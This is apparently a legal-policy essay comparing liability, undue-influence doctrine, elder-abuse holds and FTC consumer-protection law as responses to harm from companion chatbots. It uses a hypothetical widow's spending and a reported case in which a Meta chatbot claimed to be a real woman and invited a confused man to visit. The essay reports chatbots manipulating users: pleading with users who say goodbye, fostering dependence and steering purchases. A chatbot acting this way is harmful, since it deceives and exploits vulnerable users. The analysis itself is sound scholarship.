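Ignorance also weakens market pressure. Shavell's 2008 survey notes that customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller has a reason to make it safe even without liability. Some chatbot users do react to manipulation, as the goodbye experiments found, but those who haven't noticed it won't quit or sue over it.

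Victims who notice the harm must still show that the chatbot caused it. Shavell saw the same obstacle in health risks, where a lung cancer might come from a workplace, medical X-rays or neither. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) explains that if liability leaves out some of the harms that care would have prevented, the injurer takes too little care.

He also separates two questions about cause. A court looks back and asks whether this person would have come to harm anyway. The forward-looking question is whether the conduct makes harm more likely, and randomised trials can answer only that one. In the British trial, warm models produced about one extra case of wanting without liking for every 23 people. Nobody can say which of the 23 it was, so none of them has a strong claim, but a regulator can set a limit on warmth without knowing.

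Relaxing the need to prove cause might also lead providers to stop serving people in distress. Many people who turn to a chatbot are already lonely or ill, and some would have come to harm without it. Ben-Shahar points out that a firm liable for harms it could not have prevented won't take excessive care, since extra care wouldn't reduce those payments, but it may abandon a useful activity altogether.

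Small, scattered harms are the least likely to reach a court. An unwanted $30 upgrade could add up to a large loss across a million users, but none of them would find a lawsuit worthwhile. After a suicide, however, the family knows that something terrible has happened and has a strong reason to sue. Families have already sued over some deaths. In those cases q may be quite high, and the dispute is then mostly about what caused the death. The model can therefore favour liability for one harm and an early rule for another, even when the same chatbot causes both.

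### What each system costs to run

Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator must also check firms that never hurt anyone. In Shavell's example, the probability of an accident is about 0.0003. If each accident costs $200 to resolve, liability costs about six cents per firm to administer, so regulation would be cheaper only if a compliance check cost less than that. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can examine conduct in more detail than a regulator would, because they do so rarely.

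Each case is expensive, however. Estimates in the 2008 survey put legal and other costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Unlike the small, separate firms in the example, a chatbot provider offers one product to a great many people, so a regulator can audit the product once and spread the expense over all of them, whereas each lawsuit usually concerns one user. Rules that apply user by user lack this advantage. An age check costs something for every person who signs up, including the large majority who were never at risk.

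### When nobody knows what the court will require

Shavell's model assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Most accident law uses negligence, under which the firm pays only if its care fell below a standard that the court applies afterwards. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) showed that negligence liability can go wrong even if every victim sues and every firm can pay, because the firm has to choose its care before it knows the standard.

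An extra dollar of care then benefits the firm in two ways, by making an accident less likely and by making a finding of carelessness less likely. If the standard is nearly clear, a little more spending greatly reduces the chance of being found careless, and firms may overspend. If the standard is very unclear, an extra dollar hardly changes that chance, and the firm expects to win some cases it ought to lose, so it spends too little. A working version of the paper, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology with an unclear standard. The standard for companion chatbots is similarly unclear, because courts have had little time to decide what ordinary care means in a relationship that lasts for months.

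An advance standard can correct the shortfall. As in Shavell's model, it should be lower than the standard a regulator would set without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, closed a gap in the proof by adding a mild assumption.

Unpredictable courts may also keep good products off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when an innovation is worth more to society than to the firm, the state may do well to gather information early and set safety standards to reduce firms' legal risk. An early rule could encourage a firm to offer a useful chatbot, provided the regulator can judge a new product reasonably well.

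Negligence has another weakness for companion AI, because courts look at how carefully a firm acted and mostly ignore how much of the activity it carried on. A driver who takes due care pays nothing for the extra accidents that come from driving more miles. Likewise, a provider could take every expected precaution and still gain from keeping people talking for four hours a day instead of one, although longer use may itself be part of the risk. Strict liability would make the provider pay for harm from the extra hours, if anyone could prove that they caused it.

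### Harm that money cannot undo

Damages also deter too little when they fall short of the loss. Courts can value a wrecked car by what it costs to replace, but they have no similar guide for a death, a disabling illness or years of lost friendships. If a court awards half the true harm, a solvent firm behaves as it would if only half the victims sued. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that, when victims can affect their own exposure to the risk, negligence alone is inefficient if compensation for death or serious injury is only partial. The best policy may then combine a rule with liability. Shavell's 2005 survey suggests adding a fine instead, so that the injurer compensates the victim for her financial losses and pays the state for the rest. Because the fine still comes after the harm, it deters only firms that expect to be caught.

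### Where the model fits chatbots badly

In Shavell's model, a party takes care once, before a single accident. Relational harm builds up over months, and the provider can observe it and change its behaviour in that time. A rule about monitoring during use therefore falls between the two tools Shavell compared. The model also leaves out the politics of rule-making, though Shavell acknowledged that interest groups influence the actual choice between liability and regulation. A large provider might welcome a costly standard that its smaller rivals can't meet.

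The most serious gap concerns p(x), the probability of harm when x is spent on care. In the model, each extra dollar of care reduces that probability, and the regulator knows by how much. No one has published such a curve for chatbots, and some mandatory care, such as a recurring notice that the companion is software, may achieve nothing.

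## How does undue-influence law treat a party with the upper hand?

Undue influence lets a court cancel a transaction that one person obtained by abusing another's trust or dependence. The court can do this without knowing how likely the harm was or what care would have prevented it. It looks instead at how the weaker party came to agree. Lord Eldon put the question in 1807 as "how the intention was produced", and the leading English decision, the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), starts from the same phrase.

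Lawyers call undue influence *actual* when the claimant proves improper pressure, such as a threat. They call it *presumed* when she proves only a relationship of trust and a transaction that looks odd. The court then infers the abuse unless the other side gives a better explanation. Lord Clyde, a judge in Etridge, disliked these labels. He thought that influence is either undue or it isn't, and that the labels only describe different ways of proving it.

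### Pressure that a claimant can prove

In June 1964, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher in California, on charges of homosexual activity. He had gone 40 hours without sleep when the district's superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. By his account, they said they had his best interests at heart, there was no time to consult a lawyer, and the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he didn't resign at once. He signed the resignation. The criminal case collapsed the next month, but the district refused to take him back.

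In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal let Odorizzi's lawsuit over his resignation go ahead. The judges described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", and looked for weakness in one party and excessive pressure from the other. Grief or exhaustion can count as weakness. Excessive pressure usually involves several of seven signs: an unusual time, an unusual place, a demand to finish at once, dire warnings about delay, several persuaders against one person, no outside adviser, and a claim that there is no time to find one. The judges thought the district could have sought the same resignation safely by calling him to the office a day or two later, telling him he could consult anyone he liked, and letting him sleep on it.

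The court also said that a normal person facing extraordinary force is as badly matched as a weak person facing ordinary force. That might matter for chatbots that out-argue debating champions. But the judges admitted that cases about excessive strength were rare, and they would not undo the sale when a shopper buys a dress on impulse because the saleswoman "used all her wiles". A companion app that gently recommends something after eight months of friendly talk shows few of the seven signs. It sets no deadline, and any talk of money at two in the morning may happen because the user opened the app then.

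### Trust, and a transaction that needs explaining

The presumption of undue influence developed for cases where the persuasion was gentle and the claimant has little evidence of pressure. In Allcard v Skinner (1887), a woman of 26 met an Anglican sisterhood through her priest. She later joined it, took a vow of poverty, accepted a rule of obedience, and gave the mother superior large sums of money and railway stock. She could not seek outside advice without the superior's consent. She left in 1879 and sued for the gifts in 1885. The appeal judges found no excessive pressure and no personal gain for the superior, but still held that the superior had failed to disprove undue influence (Allen, *Allcard v Skinner*, 2022). The claimant still lost because she had waited six years to sue.

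Under the current test, which Lord Nicholls set out in the main speech in Etridge, a claimant must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her. She must also show a transaction that their relationship does not readily explain. The burden then moves to the stronger party, who must produce evidence that she acted freely. This is a presumption, a rule that treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it.

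Courts presume that a parent has influence over a child, a guardian over a ward, a trustee over a beneficiary, a solicitor over a client, a doctor over a patient, and a religious adviser over a follower, and they hear no argument to the contrary. They do not presume this between husband and wife, because large gifts between spouses are ordinary. Anyone outside the listed relationships, including a spouse, has to prove how much they trusted the other person.

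The doctrine requires an unusual transaction, which keeps it from applying to everyday dealings. Without this requirement, Lord Nicholls wrote, every Christmas present from a child to a parent would be suspect. The test in Allcard was whether a gift is "so large as not to be reasonably accounted for" by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. The explanation has to be stronger when the weaker party stands to lose more.

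The case closest to the widow's came the year after Etridge. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies, lived alone and had trouble walking. A neighbour, Susan Osborn, began to shop for him, visited him in hospital and provided two meals a day. He offered her his savings several times before she acted on the offer, and then gave her £297,005, almost 92% of his liquid assets. He died within weeks, and a cousin sued on behalf of the estate.

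In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the Court of Appeal set aside Mr Pritler's gift to Mrs Osborn, even though it accepted that he had meant to make it. The trial judge had believed her evidence that the gift was entirely his idea. But she had never told him the total, or that cashing in his investments would bring a tax bill of nearly £50,000, and nobody had advised him. Her lawyer argued that she had done nothing sinister. The appeal judges doubted this, because she had lied to the family's solicitors after his death, but they said that blameless conduct would not have saved the gift anyway. The court intervenes on grounds of public policy, to protect relationships of trust from abuse.

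Lord Nicholls had described the presumption differently, as an inference that the stronger party probably did take advantage. The difference matters when the stronger party can prove her own good behaviour but not that the giver acted independently. She loses under *Hammond*, and *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, a 2004 decision reported in Estates Gazette, took the same approach.

### What counts as proof of a free choice

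The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the weaker party had independent advice first. A solicitor's presence isn't enough. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar*, an appeal from the 1920s, an elderly woman gave property to her nephew. A solicitor checked that she understood the deed and was willing to sign it. But he never found out that it covered almost everything she owned, or told her that a will would have been a better way to benefit her nephew, and the gift failed. Advice must also do more than explain the gift, because a person can understand it fully and still feel unable to refuse. In *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, the court required advice to be "relevant and effective" in freeing the giver from the influence.

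An independent adviser does not have to approve of a person's decision. In Etridge, Lord Nicholls relied on an older ruling that an adult may go ahead with a decision, however unwise, once someone with no stake in it has explained the consequences.

### How a rule about past transactions changes future ones

Judges apply these rules after the money has moved, but the rules give people a reason to act earlier, without a regulator having to set a standard. Mrs Osborn could not win by showing that she had behaved well. She needed evidence from the time of the choice that Mr Pritler had chosen freely. Anyone who knows the rule and expects a large benefit from a dependent person therefore has a reason to send that person to an adviser first, or to refuse the benefit. In Shavell's terms, the presumption raises the chance that harm leads to a successful claim, because the claimant no longer has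 to prove the hardest part.

In Barclays Bank v O'Brien (1993), a husband had misled his wife about a charge on their home that secured his business borrowing. The House of Lords held that even if the bank did not deceive the wife, it can lose its security if it fails to take reasonable steps to see that she understands what she is signing. Ho (2002), in *Undue Influence*, describes the rule's purpose as protecting vulnerable guarantors while leaving banks able to enforce their securities.

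Lord Nicholls turned this into a checklist in Etridge, which decided eight related appeals together. The bank must write to the wife directly, explain why it wants a solicitor to advise her, and let her choose one. It must send the solicitor the husband's financial details and wait for written confirmation. The solicitor must meet her without her husband, warn her that she could lose her home, and make clear that the decision is hers. The bank must follow this process whenever the relationship between guarantor and debtor is not commercial, even if it has no reason to suspect anyone. The steps are meant to make it less likely that a husband will wrong his wife, not to discover whether he has.

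A bank that skips the checklist breaks no law and pays no fine. It loses the guarantee only if the wife proves that her husband misled her or abused his influence. This is weaker than an ex ante rule, but a bank cannot know in advance which wives will have a case, so it is sensible to follow the steps every time.

The O'Brien decision had not worked well on its own. It recommended that the bank meet the wife privately, but banks feared later disputes about what the manager had said and relied on solicitors' certificates instead. The wives' lawyers called the solicitors' advice a charade, and Lord Nicholls thought its quality was the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. He also conceded that only a ban on such guarantees would protect every wife. The scheme is still in use, and *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) covers the case law up to a Supreme Court decision of June 2025.

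### American definitions

American courts often turn to section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law from the American Law Institute. It defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies her in assuming that he will not act against her welfare. A contract induced this way is voidable, so the victim can cancel it or keep it.

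If someone outside the contract exerted the undue influence, the pressured party can still cancel, unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the influence, and gave value or relied on the deal. Open Casebook's *Defenses* reprints the matching rule for threats, which does not protect a party whose own agent made them. LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller* describes a case in which a woman with a history of psychiatric illness sold land at a very low price. The people who persuaded her were secretly working for the buyers, and she had no independent advice. The court applied section 177 and held that she could cancel the sale.

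*Undue Influence* (Quinn, Goldman and colleagues, 2010), a study for San Francisco's probate court, which deals with wills and with adults who cannot manage their affairs, found that California still relied on wording from 1872 and that no state's probate code clearly defined undue influence. Since 2014, section 15610.70 of California's Welfare and Institutions Code has defined it as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. A court must consider four factors, but not all four have to be present (Quinn and Heisler, 2019, *Undue Influence*). An unfair result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence (FindLaw, 2025, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*).

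| Factor | Evidence that can count | The widow's case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the victim | Age, illness, isolation, emotional distress or dependency, and whether the influencer knew | She is 74, bereaved and attached to the app, whose records would show it |
| Apparent authority of the influencer | Status as a relative, carer, professional, spiritual adviser or expert | Weak, unless the companion claimed to understand investments |
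| Tactics | Affection, intimidation, haste, secrecy, or control over information or contact with others | Plenty of affection, but no known threats or haste |
| Fairness of the result | Economic loss, a break with earlier habits, or poor value for the money | Unknown until someone values the investment and compares it with her savings |

A companion app sells affection, so its normal behavior could count as evidence against the provider. But the definition doesn't shift the burden of proof. Elder-abuse law also uses the definition, and can add damages.

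### Would the widow's claim succeed?

The English presumption would help her more, but she might not get it, because the leading cases all concern trust in other people and she trusted software. A court could treat her trust in the companion as trust in the provider, much as the Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website. It could also rely on her dependence, because Lord Nicholls said that the doctrine covers the exploitation of vulnerable people and has no single test.

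The provider would answer that she confided in the app about her husband, not her money, and that customers don't normally place this kind of trust in a company. English courts say the same about banks, though they allow exceptions. But Mrs Osborn's relationship with Mr Pritler was also mostly meals, shopping and company, and her lawyer conceded that it was one of trust. Unlike the app, though, Mrs Osborn had authority to write cheques for his bills.

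The example doesn't give enough facts to tell whether the spending calls for an explanation. The $9,000 comes to about $1,125 a month, probably in small purchases, and a judge might see it as an expensive hobby. The $40,000 is easier to question, but an investment is not a gift, because she received something for it. A judge would view the $40,000 very differently if it was nine-tenths of her savings than if it was a twentieth.

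The provider benefited from the $9,000, but the $40,000 went to its business partner, so she would claim that back from the partner. One of the Allcard judges spoke of people who benefit "directly or indirectly", which would probably cover a provider that took a commission. Her claim against the partner would depend on whether the app was acting as the partner's agent, or the partner had reason to know how the app had won her confidence. A firm that chose to sell through companion chatbots would find this hard to deny.

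If the burden did shift, the provider would have a transcript of the whole relationship, which the mother superior never had. One of the Allcard judges justified the presumption by saying that this sort of influence works in circumstances that make proof impossible. Chat logs weaken that argument, but the provider holds them, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the provider.

A message telling her to consult a financial adviser would not help much if she never saw one. Advice from another chatbot run by the same company would not be enough either, since an adviser must stand outside the relationship. It's unclear whether a rival company's chatbot would qualify. Her daughter might qualify if she knew the sums and her mother listened to her. In Allcard, the claimant's brother, a barrister, had advised her around the time of the early gifts. That helped persuade the trial judge,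 but the appeal judges thought the claimant had lacked sufficient independent advice. The provider's safest course would be to stop its companions from recommending partners' products to users who depend on the companions. Otherwise, it could give users a night to think it over, as the California judges suggested to the school district.

If she won, the court would rescind the investment, and the partner would return the $40,000 while she gave back the product. The upgrades would be harder to unwind because she has already used them. The contract stands until she chooses to cancel it, and she may lose that right if she accepts the contract after the influence has ended. After her death, her estate could sue, as Mr Pritler's did. While she is alive and content with the contract, her daughter's objection would not cancel it.

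### Harm without a transaction

Many of the worst chatbot harms, such as a user losing sleep, no longer seeing friends or coming to believe a delusion, involve no transaction for a court to cancel. The transaction doesn't have to involve money, as Odorizzi's resignation shows, but there has to be one. A court also can't give the widow back eight months or restore anyone's health.

Even where money is at stake, rescission only makes the stronger party return what it received. A provider that refunds the few payments people challenge still profits from the rest, so it has little incentive to arrange safeguards except for large gifts from people with watchful relatives.

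Courts usually see undue influence after a deal is done, but Quinn and colleagues found that social workers see it while it is happening, sometimes before any money has gone. At that stage, a California judge can appoint a conservator to manage the finances of someone substantially unable to resist undue influence. This might stop the widow's spending, but it would restrict her and leave the provider free to treat other users the same way.

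Spivack (2010), in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, makes a similar complaint about wills. Rose Lakatosh, an isolated old woman in Pennsylvania, came to depend on a visitor, Roger Jacobs. She left him nearly everything in her will and gave him power of attorney. He transferred more than $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend while she lived in squalor. A court rejected the will after she died, but the doctrine had not protected her while he was taking her money.

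### Is the presumption too hard to rebut?

Spivack also objects to the burden of proof, citing a Delaware judge who feared that people who had to disprove undue influence would rarely succeed. Allen's account of religious gifts includes an Australian case that supports this concern. A follower of Hare Krishna gave her family home to a community whose leaders had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching, but the judge still found undue influence. If a recipient can lose even after trying to talk the giver out of a gift, a cautious provider might refuse to serve lonely or elderly customers.

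Spivack adds that the doctrine is vague enough for courts to punish relationships they find strange. Lakatosh had called Jacobs an "angel of mercy", and the relatives who gained when he lost the case had mostly abandoned her. Many judges would find a friendship with an app even stranger than the one between Lakatosh and Jacobs.

But the standard is lower than these cases suggest. Law Journals' *Hart & anr v Burbidge & ors* reports a 2013 English decision that the stronger party need only show that the other party more likely than not chose freely. This is harder when the evidence that shifted the burden is stronger, but independent advice is not essential. Religious cases are few, and those in which the recipient has a good defence may never reach a reported judgment, so the defeats on record probably exaggerate the difficulty. Three of the wives in Etridge lost their appeals. A recipient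 who fails to rebut the presumption must return the benefit but pays no penalty.

Etridge also shows that judges can reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance which steps will be enough. Companion apps have no such checklist, and one would be difficult to write for the widow's $9,000. She spent it on 300 upgrades at $30 each, and nobody would send a customer to a solicitor over a $30 purchase. The judges in Hammond treated four cheques as one gift, but those cheques carried out a single decision to give everything away, whereas the widow may have decided on each upgrade separately.

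## What do elder-abuse laws add to damages after the fact?

Someone who loses an undue-influence case usually has to return only what they took. American legislators have gone further to protect older people, and often disabled adults. They first made exploitation more expensive for people who are caught, and more recently they have let banks and brokers stop a suspicious payment while the scheme is still going on.

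### Making exploitation cost more than it gains

Exploiters risked little money under the traditional undue-influence doctrine, as inheritance scholars Reid Weisbord and David Horton explain in *The New Undue Influence*, an ACTEC Foundation podcast about their 2024 article of the same name. A wrongdoer whose gift is contested may have to pay for a defence, though some courts have let even losing defendants charge that cost to the estate. The challenger normally pays her own lawyer whether she wins or loses.

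Under a 2013 reform in California, anyone who exerts undue influence in bad faith owes twice the property's value in damages, plus the winner's legal fees. New Jersey courts allow punitive damages only when the influencer is a stranger rather than a relative, according to JD Supra's *After centuries of courtroom battles, states breathe new life*.

In Shavell's model, double damages fully correct the incentive only if half of all harms end in a successful claim. If only one in 20 does, as in the earlier chatbot illustration, the provider still expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm. For companion apps, the legal fees may matter more than the double damages, because a lawyer is more likely to take on a $9,000 dispute if the provider might have to pay those fees.

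Weisbord finds it hard to imagine anyone exerting undue influence in good faith, so he thinks challengers need only allege bad faith to increase their claim. Chatbots may be an exception, because a model could learn from human writing to plead with users who say goodbye, without anyone at the company intending it. A court might then order a refund without doubling it.

Some statutes also spare the challenger from proving that the older person trusted the recipient, which is difficult once one of them is dead. Section 21380 of California's Probate Code presumes fraud or undue influence when a dependent adult signs a document making a gift to a carer during the period of care, or within 90 days before or after it. The carer must disprove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. The code lists companionship among a carer's services, but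 it was written for human carers. It also covers gifts, whereas the widow bought things. At 74, she would not count as "dependent" unless she also had trouble looking after herself, managing money or resisting fraud.

According to *Undoing Undue Influence* (Nerenberg, 2021), Maine's law shifts the burden of proof if the giver was at least 60, depended on others, had a confidential relationship with the recipient, had no independent counsel, received less than full value, and parted with at least a tenth of her estate. The widow's $40,000 would meet the last condition if her estate was worth $400,000 or less. She would still have to show that the investment was worth less than she paid.

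### What happened to recoveries in California

Horton and Weisbord tested whether the newer laws change results. In 6,817 probate and trust matters from Alameda and San Francisco counties, they found 175 undue-influence disputes. In 100 of these, the challenger used a special presumption, a civil claim for elder abuse, or a request for double damages and fees. California judges must approve most probate settlements, so the terms often appear in the court file, and the researchers could read them for 57 of the 121 disputes that settled.

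The researchers divided each settlement by what the challenger would have won at trial. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the averages as 31.5% for traditional claims and 51.9% for claims that used the newer laws. On a disputed $200,000, the difference would be about $41,000.

Yet no challenger collected double damages. Only nine disputes reached a verdict, and the challenger won one. The newer claims therefore seem to work as a threat in negotiation. The comparison can't prove this, because people with stronger evidence may be more likely to allege bad faith and would have settled for more anyway. It also rests on 57 settlements from two neighbouring counties.

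Relatives who challenged a gift did no better than other challengers, which weakens the complaint that courts use the undue influence doctrine to punish relationships they find strange. But Horton and Weisbord also found that challengers often file a probate petition and a civil complaint over the same events, which risks duplicate lawsuits and conflicting rulings. Some states have made undue influence a crime. *Inheritance Crimes* argues that they should abolish the offence, partly because probate litigation is too unreliable a basis for punishment.

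### From reporting a payment to stopping it

American financial institutions must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury, and since 2012 the electronic form has had a category for elder financial exploitation. Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, explain that reporting did little to limit losses because the money was often hard to recover once an investigation began, and because privacy laws made it difficult for advisers to discuss their worries with a client's family.

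In 2016 the association of state securities regulators approved a model law allowing brokers and investment advisers to call a contact the customer had named and delay a suspicious payment. Thirty states had similar laws by the end of 2020. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, applied similar rules nationally from 2018. Its Rule 2165 lets a broker place a hold if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer or will try to. The customer must be 65 or older, or have an impairment that leaves her unable to protect her own interests. The rule first covered only money or securities leaving the account, but FINRA later extended it to purchases and sales (SEC, 2022).

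A companion rule, 4512, requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to obtain the name of a trusted contact, who gains no power over the account. In a survey cited in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), 42% of investors had named one. Of those who hadn't, 81% did not recall being asked.

State law governs banks' holds on suspicious transactions. In its *Act No. 23 Section 17 Report on Suspicious Transaction Holds* (2026), the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation counted at least 26 states with such laws. North Carolina's took effect in July 2026 (Williamson, 2026, *New Bank Laws Aim To Halt Scams*), and PaymentsJournal's *N.C. Banks Can Freeze Some Payments for 30 Days* compares it with a stricter limit in Georgia. In August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the SEC to approve longer holds for older customers and a new, short hold for all customers.

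| Rule | Whose payments | Longest hold |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Brokers' customers aged 65 or over, and impaired adults | 25 business days, or 55 if the firm has reported the case to a state agency or court |
| Rule 2165 with the proposed change | The same | 145 business days |
| Proposed Rule 2166 | Brokers' customers of any age | 10 business days |
| Georgia | Older and vulnerable bank customers | Generally 15 business days |
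| North Carolina | Elderly or disabled bank customers | 30 business days |

These laws mostly allow banks to hold a payment without requiring them to. Rininger (2023) points out that this permission creates no legal duty to stop a scam, though he thinks it can nudge a hesitant institution into adopting a policy. A California bill would have required banks to delay suspicious transactions for at least three business days, with penalties and triple damages for failing to act, according to American Banker's *States are holding banks more accountable for elder fraud*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a hold bill in 2024. That left California with some of the strongest remedies for exploitation after it happened, but its banks still risked being sued if they interrupted it.

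### Do holds prevent losses?

The best evidence comes from comparing states that adopted the model law at different times. Carlin and colleagues did this using reports of elder exploitation in 3,139 counties from 2014 to 2020. After a state adopted the law, its counties averaged 0.186 fewer reports a month, about 14% below the usual 1.3. The drop grew from 9% in the first year to 23% in the second, which makes sense if firms needed time to train staff and wrongdoers needed time to learn of the risk.

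Police records also show a fall in financial crimes against people over 65, especially larger ones, which suggests that reports didn't fall only because phone calls cleared up more suspicions. Reports fell more where older people were more socially isolated. Customer complaints against advisers did not rise, according to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, so there is no sign that advisers abused the power.

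The study counts cases and does not estimate how much money the laws saved. It also can't separate the effect of holds from that of calls to trusted contacts, because the states introduced both together. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that nine in ten cases there involve a call to the trusted contact, with a hold as the last resort. The calls may therefore account for much of the laws' effect.

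Bankers have mixed opinions of state hold laws. Of 42 banks that had used one, 43% found it useful and a third thought it was too early to say, according to the ABA Foundation's *State 'Hold' Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Prevention*. About 45% reported negative reactions from customers, and 17% had seen customers close their accounts.

### The man who went to meet Big sis Billie

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had had cognitive problems and bouts of confusion since a stroke eight years earlier. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit a young woman in New York who was actually a chatbot. His family worried about the trip but learned about the chatbot only later (Browning 2026, *Stealing Hearts, and Data*).

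The chatbot was "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta runs on Facebook Messenger. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025), which draws on transcripts the man's family shared, reports that the chatbot repeatedly told him it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He fell while rushing in the dark to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

Meta had more than 200 pages of internal standards for its chatbots, but they did not stop the chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. The chats opened with a warning that information might be inaccurate, which was unlikely to make a confused man realize that the girlfriend he was chatting with did not exist. Meta declined to comment on his death. After Reuters asked about the standards, the company removed passages that allowed romantic role-play with children and said it was revising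 the document.

A rule that protects only people under 18 would not have covered him. FINRA's definition of a vulnerable customer fits him by both age and impairment, but he was not moving any money, so a bank or broker would have had no transaction to hold. A trusted contact might have helped more. If Meta had known whom to call, and had been required to call when its chatbot invited him to meet, his family would have learned before he left that the invitation came from a chatbot. Such a duty would also expose users' private conversations to relatives, even when the users are not confused and would rather keep a romance private.

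### A hold on the widow's $40,000

Suppose the widow pays for her investment from a brokerage account. She is old enough for Rule 2165 to apply, but her broker also needs a reasonable belief that someone is exploiting her before placing a hold. The broker sees a customer putting a large sum into an unfamiliar product, but can't see the eight months of conversation behind it. The provider has that record, but no hold law requires it to warn anyone, and its business partner is making the sale. If the broker asks who recommended the product and she mentions her companion, the broker might look more closely. Even then, a lawful sale of a poor investment may not count as exploitation.

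If the broker did place a hold, it could last three to five weeks, or about eleven if the broker reported the case to a state agency. The broker would also tell the widow's trusted contact. If that was her daughter, the daughter would hear about the investment before the money was gone, but she could only try to talk her mother out of it. If nobody found evidence of exploitation, the hold would expire and the widow could go ahead.

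FINRA hopes that a delay will let a firm talk to the customer away from the wrongdoer's influence. This suits a telephone scam that depends on urgency. But the widow would keep talking to the app every day of the hold, and no hold law would stop the app from bringing up the investment again.

A hold would also do nothing about the $9,000, because a $30 upgrade would not look suspicious and is far below the $5,000 at which banks must report.

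### Do these rules treat old age as incapacity?

Most people over 65 are mentally sound. Carlin and colleagues cite an estimate that 15% to 20% of them have mild cognitive impairment. Letting a broker delay a healthy 66-year-old's payment for longer than a 64-year-old's can seem insulting. The proposed maximum hold of 145 business days is nearly seven months, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* quotes an industry group's objection to "months-long freezes" for customers who have done nothing wrong. FINRA accepts that some investors will feel they lose more autonomy from a hold than they gain in protection, and says it cannot measure the indirect costs.

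A firm can't place a hold because of age alone; it must also have reason to suspect exploitation. Protecting people from undue influence doesn't imply that they are incapable. The San Francisco probate court's study, published by California Courts (2024), quotes a ruling that "soundness of mind and body does not imply immunity from undue influence". FINRA's main reasons for longer holds are that older people often can't earn back what they lose, and that public agencies exist to investigate their cases. The first reason applies equally to a 40-year-old who can't work.

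Vermont's regulator recommends holds for customers of any age. It reports that people under 50 made most of the investment and employment scam complaints that gave the victim's age, and warns that staff who watch only older customers will miss other victims. FINRA's proposed ten-day hold would also apply at any age. A rule without an age limit seems a better model for companion chatbots, since the persuasion experiments found large effects in adults generally. Isolation may also be a better guide than age to who needs help, because the model law worked best where older people had fewer social ties. A bank has little way of knowing which customers are isolated, but a companion app's provider may have a daily record of it.

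## What can consumer-protection law do before anyone is injured?

An agency can use consumer-protection law to change how a company treats all its customers before any of them has lost money, whereas a hold stops one customer's payment for a few weeks. The main American statute, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it nationally, and each state has a similar law that its attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can enforce.

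### Deception and unfairness

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. Leaving out an important fact can be enough. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. If a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would take the message. Meta's chatbot told a confused 76-year-old that it was a real woman, and an agency could have challenged that statement the first time the chatbot made it. A companion that says "I missed you" is a harder case, because a reasonable adult knows that software doesn't miss people, even if the words affect him.

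A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statement. Since 1994 the FTC Act has defined an unfair practice as one that "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury" to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is injured. It can also ask a court to stop a company that is about to break the law.

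A federal appeals court has questioned the FTC's view of how likely an injury must be. After the medical laboratory LabMD exposed a file of patient data on a file-sharing network, the FTC ruled in 2016 that a small chance of a large harm was enough. In a preliminary ruling, the court doubted that "likely" could describe something improbable. It cancelled the FTC's order in 2018 for another reason, which was that the order told LabMD to run a reasonable security programme without naming the conduct LabMD had to stop.

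The FTC could bring an unfairness case against companion apps that plead with users who say goodbye. An order to stop the pleas would be specific enough. Their benefits are small, since they do nothing for the user and one of the six audited apps did not use them. Injury would be harder to show, because the most effective plea kept people for less than a minute and a half longer, and anyone can close an app. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, but emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which weakens a case based on guilt and loneliness. The case would be stronger if the app also tried to sell something when users said goodbye.

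### Cooling-off rules and the presumption of pressure

In a case under section 5, the FTC has to prove deception or unfairness against each company separately. A company that loses for the first time usually gets an order and pays a civil penalty only if it later disobeys the order. Once the FTC has written a general rule, it has to prove only that a company broke the rule, and it can seek more than $50,000 for each knowing violation, starting with the first.

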